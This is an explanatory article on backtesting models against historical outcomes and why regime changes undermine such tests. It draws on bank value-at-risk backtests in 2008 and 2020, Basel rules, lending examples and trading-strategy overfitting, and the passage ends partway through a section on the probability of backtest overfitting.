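# Backtesting on historical outcomes as validation for AI decisions when conditions change

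## What a backtest is and what a regime change does to it

A backtest runs a model on past data as if the outcomes were still unknown, then scores it against what happened. Banks backtest their estimates of trading losses, investors backtest trading strategies, and epidemiologists backtest forecasts of hospital admissions. Weather and climate scientists do much the same and call it a hindcast. The method also suits AI developers because it is fast and puts nobody at risk. They can run last year's loan applications or chatbot conversations through a new system and count the errors before anyone depends on it.

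A backtest measures performance under the conditions that produced the data. If those conditions last, the score is a fair guide to future performance. A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces the data, so that relations which held before no longer hold. After a regime change, the score may be worthless even though it looks the same as before.

### The procedure

Simonian (2024), in *Investment Model Validation*, a guide for the investment industry, describes backtesting as a comparison of a model's predictions with actual outcomes over some historical period. Done properly, it is a loop:

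1. Choose a past date. Forecasters call this the forecast origin.
2. Restrict the model to what somebody could have known on that date.
3. Record the model's prediction, or the decision it would have led to (approve the loan, buy the share).
4. Score that against the outcome.
5. Move the date forward and repeat.

The hard part of a backtest is restricting the model to information that was available at the date in question. Using later information is called look-ahead bias, and it usually makes a model look better than it is. Some forms are easy to spot once pointed out. If a researcher tests a stock-picking model on the companies in today's share index, the test includes companies that joined the index because they had done well and leaves out those that went bust. Other forms arise in routine data handling and are harder to notice. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann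 and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a one-day-ahead model whose inputs include totals for the whole day. Those totals aren't complete until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five can't run the model until the day it is meant to predict.

The hardest form to remove sits in the researcher's head. Since the 2008 financial crisis, as Simonian points out, nobody would build a model of credit risk that ignored the link between credit and share prices, though before the crisis this was fairly common. So a model from 2015 that does well in a backtest over 2008 has had help. (Language models have a more literal version of this problem, since their training text may already describe the outcomes.)

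A related problem is that statistical offices publish a first figure for, say, economic output, and then revise it for years. The data as they stood on a given date are called a data vintage, and a sound backtest uses the vintage from its forecast origin, errors included. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems that use language models, treats this point-in-time reconstruction as a strict requirement. Reconstructing a vintage takes work because many databases keep only the latest version.

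### Scoring the predictions

A score means little without a baseline, a simple forecast that a model must beat to be worth using. The usual baseline is "no change", which predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's. It is harder to beat than it sounds. If a series is a random walk, where each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise, "no change" is the best possible forecast, and Hewamalage and colleagues note that any complex model that appears to beat it was lucky. Share prices and wind speeds are close to random walks.

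For forecasts in the form of probabilities, the oldest widely used score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Monday, 70% on Tuesday and 20% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday:

$$\frac{(0.9-1)^2 + (0.7-0)^2 + (0.2-0)^2}{3} = \frac{0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04}{3} = 0.18$$

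A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Somebody who said 50% every day would have scored 0.25, and somebody who said one third every day (the true share of rainy days, which nobody knew in advance) would have scored 0.22. The forecaster beat both, though three days are far too few to tell skill from luck. Brier (1950) introduced the score at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His example used ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%. His numbers are twice the modern ones because he added the error for "no rain" to the error for "rain".

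Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the scoring system instead of studying the weather. His score removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but reports *q*, the score to expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and this is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 100% to look decisive should expect 0.30 instead of 0.21. A score with this property, that honest probabilities give the best expected result, is a proper score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces the definition back to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

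The Brier score partly measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak standard, however. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day for a picnic. The Brier score also rewards separating wet days from dry ones, which *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on improving existing forecasts, calls refinement.

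When a model gives a range instead of a probability, the matching check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Intervals labelled 90% should contain about 90% of outcomes. Very wide intervals can easily meet that standard, so a backtest should check width as well as coverage.

### Which data to hold back

In much of machine learning, the default is a random split, which means shuffling all the records, fitting the model on most of them, and testing it on the rest. When the records span a period of time, the model is then fitted on some records that are later than the ones it is tested on. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared this method with a chronological split, using data from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Each model's test error was nearly the same across ten random splits. This consistency was weak evidence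 of robustness, because almost every test reading had neighbours in time among the training data, so the models only had to fill small gaps. The chronological split reversed the ranking of the two families of models.

An out-of-time test avoids this by fitting the model on all data up to a certain date and testing it on later data. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared these time-based splits with random splits of the same sizes on eight industrial datasets, including one on loan defaults. Random splits could give overly optimistic scores and favoured some methods over others. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, lost part of its lead over simple neural networks when the test data came from a later period.

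How much shuffling inflates a score varies a lot. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found an average gap of 0.023 on 14 datasets with real timestamps, measured in AUC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 57% of those datasets showed a gap in the expected direction, and 92 sets of currency data showed essentially none. Hewamalage and colleagues accept shuffling for models that predict a series purely from its own recent values, provided the errors show no leftover pattern over time. All of this concerns ordinary drift, so it is weak evidence about how far a score can fall after a real break.

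A single split by time can mislead because the test period may be unusual. A rolling-origin test, called walk-forward in finance, repeats the exercise by fitting on data up to a date, predicting the next stretch, and then moving the date forward. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (Liu, 2026) shows how findings can depend on the window tested. Liu trained models on five days of advertising data to predict clicks and tested them on the days that followed. For the simplest model, a random split reported only 55% to 62% of the calibration error that appeared on the next day, and its ranking scores were also too good. When Liu moved the training window forward by one day, the random split still understated calibration error, but its ranking scores were no longer better than the next day's.

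Rolling-origin tests also require a choice about whether to keep old data. An expanding window keeps all of it, which helps when data are scarce. A fixed-length window drops the oldest records as it moves, on the assumption that they describe conditions that no longer exist. Simonian asks whether an economy in which people still used the horse and buggy is relevant to today's markets. There's no general answer, and the lending example below shows how either choice can hurt.

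All the dates in a rolling-origin test lie in the past, and its designers have lived through them, so their knowledge of what happened can affect even a carefully run test. In a prospective test, people fix the predictions before the outcomes exist, so nobody can look ahead, even by accident. They then have to wait for the outcomes, and the test still covers only the conditions that occur during the wait.

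### Two kinds of change

Let *x* be the information a model receives about a case and *y* the outcome. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in *p(x)*, the mix of inputs, and concept shift as a change in *p(y|x)*, the chance of each outcome given the inputs. Real changes nearly always combine the two, but they affect a backtest very differently.

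In an invented example, a lender approves 1,000 loans a month, all to people whose repayments will take less than 30% of their income. Half of the borrowers are below 20%, and 1% of them default within a year. The other half are between 20% and 30%, and 3% of them default. The lender therefore forecasts 20 defaults per 1,000 loans. Every month it checks the loans it approved twelve months earlier, and the approval rule fails the test if more than 35 have defaulted. Over ten years, the rule passes all 120 tests.

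Suppose the lender starts to attract people on tighter budgets, so that nine in ten borrowers come from the upper band. Expected defaults rise to 28 per 1,000. This is covariate shift, and the lender could have worked out the new figure from its old records, because the default rate within each band hasn't changed.

Suppose instead that the borrowers stay the same, but at the start of the eleventh year house prices fall and nobody is buying. Prices had risen throughout the previous ten years, and two of every three borrowers who ran out of money had sold their house and repaid the loan. Now all three default. The application forms look the same as before, but the default rate has tripled in each band and is now 60 per 1,000 overall. This is concept shift, and no reworking of the old forms would have revealed it.

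The monthly test also detects the slump late, because the loans it scores in the first month spent eleven of their twelve months in the old market. If defaults are spread evenly over the year, the expected count rises by a little over 3 a month and passes 35 only in the fifth month. By then the lender has approved another 5,000 loans, and if the slump continues, about 300 of them will default instead of 100. Refitting on all eleven years of data would give a forecast of about 24 per 1,000, which is still far too low. Refitting on the latest year alone would give 60, but a lender who always refits this way will have no slump data left a year after the slump ends.

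None of the 120 passes came from a period of falling house prices, so they provide no evidence about what happens when prices fall.

The lender's main problem was that its form left out a variable that mattered. This seems to be common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, looked at 169 cases in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when they moved it from one population to another. In 87% of them, more than half of the loss came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, which the researchers suspect was due to missing variables. In one case, a model of incomes in California lost 10.3 points when moved to Puerto Rico. Adding one census variable, ability to speak English, cut the loss to 2.1 points.

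Those results come mostly from comparisons between places, so they don't establish that concept shift also dominates over time. In the one comparison over time reported in detail, between 2010 and 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and the changed relation accounted for only 13% of that drop. Covariate shift can also be worse than the lending example suggests. If the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, there are no past cases to reweight, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is then not well defined.

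### Forecasts, decisions and the eight cases

Validating a decision is harder than validating a forecast. A forecast can be checked against what happened, but a decision has to be judged by the results of acting on it, and historical data rarely include the outcomes of actions nobody took. Better forecasts can also have little effect on the results of decisions. In Liu's advertising data, corrections that removed up to 61% of the calibration error changed profits in a simulated auction by at most about a quarter of a percent. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) cautions that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

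That guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so much of the useful evidence for such systems has to come from fields where people have relied on backtests for longer. The eight cases below come from finance, public health, weather, housing and AI itself. We can say what the test covered and missed in each case, and each case tests a different part of the procedure. The bank and flu cases concern relationships that stopped holding, the trading case concerns the number of strategies people try before they pick one, and the weather case concerns inputs beyond the historical range. The COVID-19 case is a large prospective test of forecasts. The Zillow case concerns house-buying decisions that affect their own outcomes, and the language model case concerns forecasters that may have been trained on the outcomes they are asked to predict. OpenAI's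 replay of old conversations is the closest of the eight to a backtest of a general-purpose AI system before its release.

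## Bank risk models: a legally required backtest in 2008 and 2020

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital against possible losses. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks calculate the amount with their own models if they backtest those models daily. A bank whose model fails the backtest must hold more capital. In the market crises of 2008 and 2020, models with good records failed within weeks.

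### Value at risk

The models estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% is $10 million, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

A common way to calculate it is historical simulation:

1. Take the bank's positions at the close of business today.
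2. Apply the market moves of each of the past 250 trading days (about a year) to those positions, which gives 250 hypothetical profits and losses.
3. Rank them from worst to best.
4. Read off the loss at the 1% mark. As 1% of 250 is two and a half days, a typical choice is the third-worst loss.

The method needs no theory of how prices behave, and it automatically accounts for which assets have tended to fall together. But it assumes that the past window is a fair sample of what could happen tomorrow, as the Swiss bank UBS acknowledged in its annual report for 2008. UBS used a five-year window, which generally covers the ups and downs of a market cycle but makes VaR slow to react when markets turn volatile.

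### The 1996 test

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision drafts standards that national regulators write into their own rules. Under the Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares each day's 99% value at risk (VaR) with the next day's trading result. A loss larger than VaR is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the last twelve months, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

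Despite its name, this backtest is prospective, because the bank calculates VaR before the next day's result exists. UBS didn't restate its figures, even if it later corrected the value of a position. So look-ahead bias can't explain the failures described below.

If exceptions are independent of one another, and each day has a chance *p* of producing one, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

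$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{250-k}$$

If the model is accurate, *p* is 0.01, and the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, or about 89% in total. If the bank's VaR is too low and covers only 98% of days, *p* is 0.02, and the chances are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, or about 44% in total. A model that averages twice as many exceptions as it should will therefore have four or fewer in nearly half of all years.

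The Basel Committee recognised that no single pass mark would clear most accurate models and also catch most inaccurate ones. It created three zones instead. A bank's capital requirement is a multiple of its VaR, and the multiplier depends on the zone:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
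| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank needs a VaR nearly 25% larger to cover 99% of days than to cover 97%. The gap is probably larger in practice, because real trading results have more extreme losses than a normal distribution.

In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound if it wants to avoid the higher multiplier. In the red zone, the increase is close to automatic. Even so, the largest increase, from 3 to 4, raises the capital requirement by only a third, and it's the same for 10 exceptions as for 50. (A supervisor can also forbid a bank to use its model.)

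The backtest's outcome also depends on how the "trading result" is defined. Fee income is fairly steady and can hide losses that the model should have covered. Trades made during the day add swings that VaR was never meant to include. The Basel Committee therefore urged banks to run the test twice, once on actual results and once on what the previous evening's positions would have earned if left unchanged.

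### Testing the count and the clustering

The economist Paul Kupiec published the standard statistical test of the number of exceptions in 1995. If a model promises an exception rate of *p* and produces *x* exceptions in *T* days, his statistic is

$$LR_{count} = -2\ln\frac{(1-p)^{T-x}\,p^{x}}{(1-\hat p)^{T-x}\,\hat p^{\,x}}, \qquad \hat p = \frac{x}{T}$$

The top of the fraction is the likelihood of the record if the promised rate is right, and the bottom is its likelihood at the rate that occurred. The statistic is 0 when the two rates match, and for an accurate model it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With that cutoff, 250 days and a promised rate of 1%, the test accepts one to six exceptions. It rejects seven or more and, unlike the Basel zones, also rejects zero, because a model with no exceptions is probably setting VaR too high.

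Kupiec's test ignores when the exceptions happen. A model with ten exceptions in 1,000 days scores a perfect 0 even if all ten came in the same fortnight. Peter Christoffersen addressed this in 1998 with a test of whether an exception today makes one tomorrow more likely. Let *n*₀₁ be the number of times that a day without an exception preceded a day with one, and define *n*₀₀, *n*₁₀ and *n*₁₁ in the same way. Then

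$$LR_{cluster} = -2\ln\frac{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}{(1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}}}$$

where π₀₁ is the share of exception-free days that an exception followed, π₁₁ is the share of exception days that another exception followed, and π is the overall rate. The cut-off is again about 3.84. Analysts often add the two statistics together to test the count and the clustering at once, with a cut-off of 5.99.

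Clustering matters most after a regime change. A bank can earn back one bad loss before the next if they come months apart, but not if they come in the same week. Clustering also gives an earlier signal than the total number of exceptions, which has to build up before it looks unusual. Two exceptions in a row are suspicious straight away, because an accurate 99% model has only about a 2.5% chance of producing such a pair in a whole year. The test compares only neighbouring days, so exceptions on every second day would pass as unclustered.

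### The exceptions of 2007 and 2008

UBS had no exceptions between 1998 and the summer of 2007, then 16 in a single quarter, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. Credit Suisse, the other large Swiss bank, had seven in the same quarter, after two in the first half of the year. UBS reported 29 exceptions for 2007 and 50 for 2008, when an accurate model would have had two or three a year. Fifty exceptions in 250 days score about 214 on Kupiec's test, which rejects a model that scores above 3.84. UBS was an extreme case, but *The risk of value-at-risk*, Campbell's survey of major banks for Risk magazine, reported that exceptions rose sharply in 2008.

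UBS had no exceptions from the start of 1999 to the middle of 2007, before the crisis, though an accurate model should have produced about 21. If exceptions were independent, the chance of having none was about one in two billion. They weren't fully independent, so the true chance was higher, but UBS's VaR was very probably too high for ordinary markets. It was still far too low for the crisis. A bank could easily have read those years as evidence of a safety margin, but they mainly showed how the model performed in calm markets.

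UBS attributed the exceptions mainly to extreme market moves and to hedges that stopped working. A hedge is a position that should gain when another one loses. In the previous five years of data, these gains and losses had largely offset each other, so the simulation produced a small combined risk. In the crisis, many of the positions stopped offsetting each other. Something similar but simpler happened to the lender in the earlier example, whose borrowers could no longer sell their houses.

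The 50 exceptions also leave out the assets that had caused the most famous losses. On 1 January 2008, UBS removed its hard-to-sell US mortgage positions, including its subprime securities, from VaR and put them under separate controls. Later that year, it removed its securities backed by student loans from both the regulatory VaR and the backtest because they too had become hard to sell. Partly because of these removals, UBS's average one-day VaR fell from 159 million Swiss francs in 2007 to 133 million in 2008. The VaR figures alone would have made 2008 look like the safer year, although the bank as a whole lost slightly more than 20 billion francs that year.

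The backtest gave little or no advance warning, because the run of exceptions began in the same quarter that UBS recognised the extent of its subprime exposure. The Swiss banking supervisor's *UBS Subprime Report* (SFBC, 2008) examines why the bank did not recognise this until August 2007.

Swiss supervisors made the penalty steeper than the international Basel standard. Credit Suisse's *Basel II Pillar 3* (2009), a disclosure of its capital position, notes that they applied higher multipliers to banks with more than ten exceptions.

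### March 2020 and the rolling window

The stock market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how a rolling window behaves in a crisis. Consider a fund that holds only the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and sets its 99% VaR at the third-worst daily loss of the previous 250 trading days. On 21 February 2020, its VaR was 2.6% of its value, and it hadn't had an exception for a year. Over the next 16 trading days it had eight:

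| Date in 2020 | VaR for the day | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 25 February | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 27 February | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 5 March | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 9 March | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| 11 March | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 12 March | 4.4% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 4.9% | 12.0% |

VaR rises late because the third-worst loss can't reach crisis size until there have been three losses of that size. Here it reached 7.6% on 17 March 2020, four trading days before the index hit its low. It stayed at 7.6% for almost a year, although markets calmed down long before then. In March 2021 it dropped to 3.5% within two weeks, only because the losses of March 2020 left the window. The fund would have been free to take about twice as much risk, though nothing in the market justified it.

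A longer window lengthens both delays. With five years of data, the 1% mark is roughly the thirteenth-worst loss, so it takes about thirteen crisis-sized losses to bring VaR fully up to date. Those losses then stay in the data for five years. UBS used a five-year window in 2008. Banks can shorten the delays by giving recent days more weight, but a model that relies only on past prices can't respond to a crisis before prices start to move.

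The fund's record also shows the value of testing for clustering. By 26 February it had two exceptions in 250 days, which is well inside the green zone and scores only 0.1 on Kupiec's test. But they came on consecutive days, and Christoffersen's statistic was already 7.5, above the cut-off of 3.84, though that cut-off is only approximate with so few exceptions. The index then fell another 28%. The Basel count didn't reach the yellow zone until 9 March, and it stopped at eight exceptions, which means a multiplier of 3.75.

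Real banks hold a mixture of positions, and some made money in March 2020, but many had runs of exceptions too. Higher multipliers would have increased their capital requirements just when supervisors wanted them to keep lending and trading. At the end of March, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority let British banks offset the effect of new exceptions by reducing a separate capital charge. In April, the European Central Bank compensated by lowering another part of the multiplier, which it sets itself. An EU law passed in June went further by letting supervisors exclude exceptions from 2020 and 2021 from the count, provided that they didn't come from a fault in the model.

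The Basel Committee anticipated this in 1996, when it wrote that a major regime shift could produce many exceptions in a short time, all with the same cause, and that a supervisor might then only require the bank to update its model quickly. It wanted such leniency only in "the most extraordinary circumstances", and March 2020 probably qualified. The argument for relief is that eight exceptions in one crash are closer to one piece of evidence against a model than to eight. The argument against it is that banks hold this capital for crashes, and they have less reason to build cautious models if they expect supervisors to waive the penalty. If exceptions during a regime change are poor evidence of a model's quality, as relief implies, then a lack of exceptions beforehand is equally poor evidence of how the model will perform during one.

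### Changes to the rules after 2008

The most direct response was to stop relying on recent data alone. In January 2009 the Basel Committee proposed that banks also calculate stressed VaR, which applies the market moves of a past crisis to a bank's current positions. The final rules required banks to use a continuous twelve-month period of severe stress, which for many banks meant 2008.

If the fund above had set its VaR at 8.8%, the third-worst daily loss of the S&P 500 in 2008, it would have had two exceptions in February and March 2020 instead of eight. It would also have entered 2020 with more than three times its actual VaR, and would have needed correspondingly more capital through years of calm markets. Basing VaR on 2008 worked because the 2020 crash had daily losses of similar size. The method offers much less protection against a crisis with no precedent in the data. A bank that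 chose its stressed period in 2006 would have found many falls in share prices in the recent market record, but no nationwide fall in US house prices.

A second change was to account for the size of losses beyond VaR. Two portfolios can both have a 99% VaR of $10 million even if one loses $12 million on its worst days and the other loses $500 million. Their expected shortfall would differ, because it is the average loss on the worst days. The Basel Committee's revised rules, finished in 2019, use the average over the worst 2.5% of outcomes and calibrate it to a stressed period. For normally distributed results, the average over the worst 2.5% is almost equal to 99% VaR, so the two measures differ mainly when extreme losses are larger than a normal distribution predicts. Expected shortfall calculated from a calm year still reflects only that year's conditions, so most of the protection against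 a regime change comes from the stressed calibration.

Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest. Each day's loss can be checked against VaR, but expected shortfall is an average of extreme losses, which no single day can confirm or contradict. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule for expected shortfall alone can make honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy, although rules that score it jointly with VaR can. The revised standard therefore sets capital by expected shortfall but still runs the backtest on VaR.

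The revised rules also test individual trading desks, which makes it harder for one desk's gains to hide another's faulty model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* includes these desk-level backtests. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%. The desk must also pass a profit-and-loss attribution test. For each of 250 days, the bank compares the profit or loss calculated by its risk model with that calculated by the traders' own, more detailed pricing systems for the same positions. A desk is in the green zone if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and closely matching distributions.

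This test is designed to detect missing variables, a problem UBS had. In June 2008 UBS changed its model to distinguish more finely between bonds, insurance contracts on single companies' debt, and contracts on whole indices of such debt. If a model treats two of these positions as exposed to the same risk, it offsets one against the other, and VaR omits the risk that their prices will move apart. An attribution test can reveal this simplification before it causes a large loss, but only if the prices have already moved apart somewhat during the 250 days of the test.

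In a stress test, the bank specifies a scenario, such as a 40% fall in share prices along with a jump in borrowing costs, and calculates what it would lose, without estimating how likely that loss is. The scenario can combine events that have never occurred together, which a backtest cannot do. But there is no record to score a stress test against, and its result depends heavily on the imagination of the people who write the scenarios. UBS had stress tests before the crisis but declined to publish the numbers because banks' methods differed so much that comparisons could be highly misleading.

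In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed, or lost some ruinous amount, and its staff work backwards to find what could have caused this. If managers at the lender in the earlier example had asked what could triple its defaults, a loan officer might well have pointed out that the business depended on borrowers in trouble being able to sell their houses. The exercise requires no data from a slump, but someone involved must understand how the business makes its money. It also can't show how likely the scenario is.

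### The rules in late 2026

Countries have been slow to adopt the revised market-risk rules. Swiss banks have followed them since January 2025. The European Commission postponed them for a second time in June 2025, to January 2027. US regulators proposed a version in 2023 and began redrafting it after banks objected.

From 2011 to April 2026, the main US document on bank models in general, including those for lending and fraud, was a guidance letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies then replaced it with new guidance, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance lists out-of-time tests and backtests among the ways to check a model, and it recommends continued monitoring as markets and customers change. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before finishing its validation, with limits on use or closer monitoring in the meantime.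 The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still criticize unsafe practices.

The April guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover a bank's use of a language model to handle payments or loan applications. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that does. Its title, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is the US government's new term for AI in general, not just systems smarter than people. The framework suggests that controls should depend on the harm a system could do rather than on how advanced it is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026).

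The framework also covers testing and monitoring. Banks may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But the framework is not binding. A bank whose trading model has ten exceptions in a year can expect a higher capital requirement. For AI systems, neither the April guidance nor the November framework sets a number of errors at which a bank must hold more capital or switch the system off.

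## Trading strategies: the best of many backtests

A bank that backtests its risk model gets one result, but an investor looking for a trading strategy can test thousands of candidates on the same price history in an afternoon and keep the one with the best score. That score is partly due to luck, because it was selected from so many, and it can look excellent even if none of the candidates has any predictive power.

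*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) compares reporting only the best of many backtests to an old fraud. A manager emails a stock market forecast to 10,240 people, telling half of them that prices will rise next month and the other half that they will fall. Each month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest in the same way. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and they may well hand over their savings. They could recognize the record as luck only if they knew about the other 10,230. Investors who aren't told how many backtests were tried are equally unable to judge the best one, though the person reporting it usually doesn't mean to mislead them.

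### How good the best of 100 looks

The usual score for a trading strategy is the Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe. It divides a strategy's average excess return (the return beyond what a safe asset such as a government bond would have paid) by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation per period, and there are *q* periods in a year, the annual ratio is

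$$SR = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{q}$$

A strategy that beats the safe asset by 6% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The US stock market's ratio has been roughly 0.4 over the long run.

A backtest only estimates this ratio. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, the measured ratio over *y* years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. Over five years that is 0.45, so a single strategy without skill has a 1.3% chance of scoring above 1. If a researcher tries 100 such strategies with independent results, the chance that at least one scores above 1 is 72%.

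Bailey and colleagues give an approximation for the score to expect from the best of *N* independent strategies without skill:

$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here γ is about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), *e* is about 2.718, and *Z*⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For 100 strategies, the two points are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket comes to 2.53. Dividing by √5 for a five-year backtest gives 1.13. So the best of 100 worthless strategies should look more than twice as good as the stock market, even though its expected excess return from then on is zero.

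The table applies the formula to other searches. Its last column is explained in the next part.

| Strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Years of data at which the expected best falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 | 23.7 |

Most of the inflation in the best score comes early. The first 100 attempts raise its expected value from 0 to 1.13, and the next 999,900 nearly double it.

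Real candidates are rarely independent, which reduces the effect. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and tried 8,800 monthly trading rules on them, varying the day to trade, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The formula predicts 1.9 for 8,800 independent rules, but many of these rules were nearly identical, and 1.27 is about what 100 independent rules would produce. A significance test that ignored the search still gave a less than 1% chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero, although the prices contained no pattern.

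### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction is the minimum backtest length, which comes from solving the formula for *y*. A researcher picks the Sharpe ratio that would count as impressive, counts the strategies tried, and works out how many years of data would bring the expected best worthless score down to that ratio:

$$y_{\min} \approx \left(\frac{(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}(1-1/N)+\gamma\,Z^{-1}(1-1/(Ne))}{SR_{target}}\right)^{2} < \frac{2\ln N}{SR_{target}^{2}}$$

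With five years of data and a target of 1, the limit is 45 strategies. Even at that limit, a search over 45 worthless strategies has about a 44% chance of finding one that scores above 1. Bailey and colleagues describe meeting the minimum backtest length as necessary but not sufficient.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, measures how far a winning score exceeds what the search alone would produce. The calculation has four steps:

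1. Record the Sharpe ratio of every strategy tried, per day if the returns are daily, and calculate the variance *V* of those ratios.
2. Multiply √*V* by the bracket in the formula for the expected best. The result is the threshold *SR*₀, the score that luck would give the winner.
3. Subtract the threshold from the winner's measured ratio.
4. Divide by the standard error of the measured ratio, and convert the result to a probability with the normal distribution function Φ.

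In symbols, if *R* is the winner's measured ratio over *T* observations and *s* is its standard error,

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{R-SR_0}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(1-\gamma_3 R+\frac{(\gamma_4-1)R^2}{4}\right)$$

where γ₃ is the skewness of the returns and γ₄ their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are. Skewness and kurtosis matter for strategies that earn a little on most days and occasionally lose a lot, because a calm stretch flatters them. Rare large losses make the skewness negative, which increases the standard error and lowers the result.

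Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,250 days, its returns are normal, and the 100 ratios vary as much as they would by chance. If it had been the only strategy tried, the threshold would be zero and the formula would give 0.9996. With the threshold for 100 trials, the formula gives 0.79. This means that a strategy whose true ratio equaled the threshold would have an observed ratio below 1.5 in 79% of cases, short of the usual 95% standard.

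The result depends on the researcher reporting every trial. If they report only 10 of the 100, the same record scores 0.96 and passes. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes the count from a ledger that automatically records every strategy its search evaluates. Without a ledger, people forget abandoned ideas, and nobody can count the strategies that other researchers tried on the same prices. Investors have commonly halved any Sharpe ratio they were shown, and Harvey (2013) proposed replacing that flat cut with one based on the number of tests.

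Another option is to hold back the last part of the data and test only the winning strategy on it. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) objects mainly that experienced researchers already know how markets behaved in the held-back period, and that the method ignores the number of trials. The second objection seems too strong to me if the researcher uses the held-back data only once, for one strategy, because the score then has no selection bias. But people who get a bad result tend to try another strategy, and after a few rounds the held-back data have become part of the search. If the held-back period is only a year, the standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio is about 1, so the test can barely distinguish a good strategy from a worthless one.

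The same paper proposes splitting the data in thousands of ways instead of once. Its measure, the probability of backtest overfitting, is the chance that the strategy with the best score in one half of the data lands in the bottom half of the ranking in the other:

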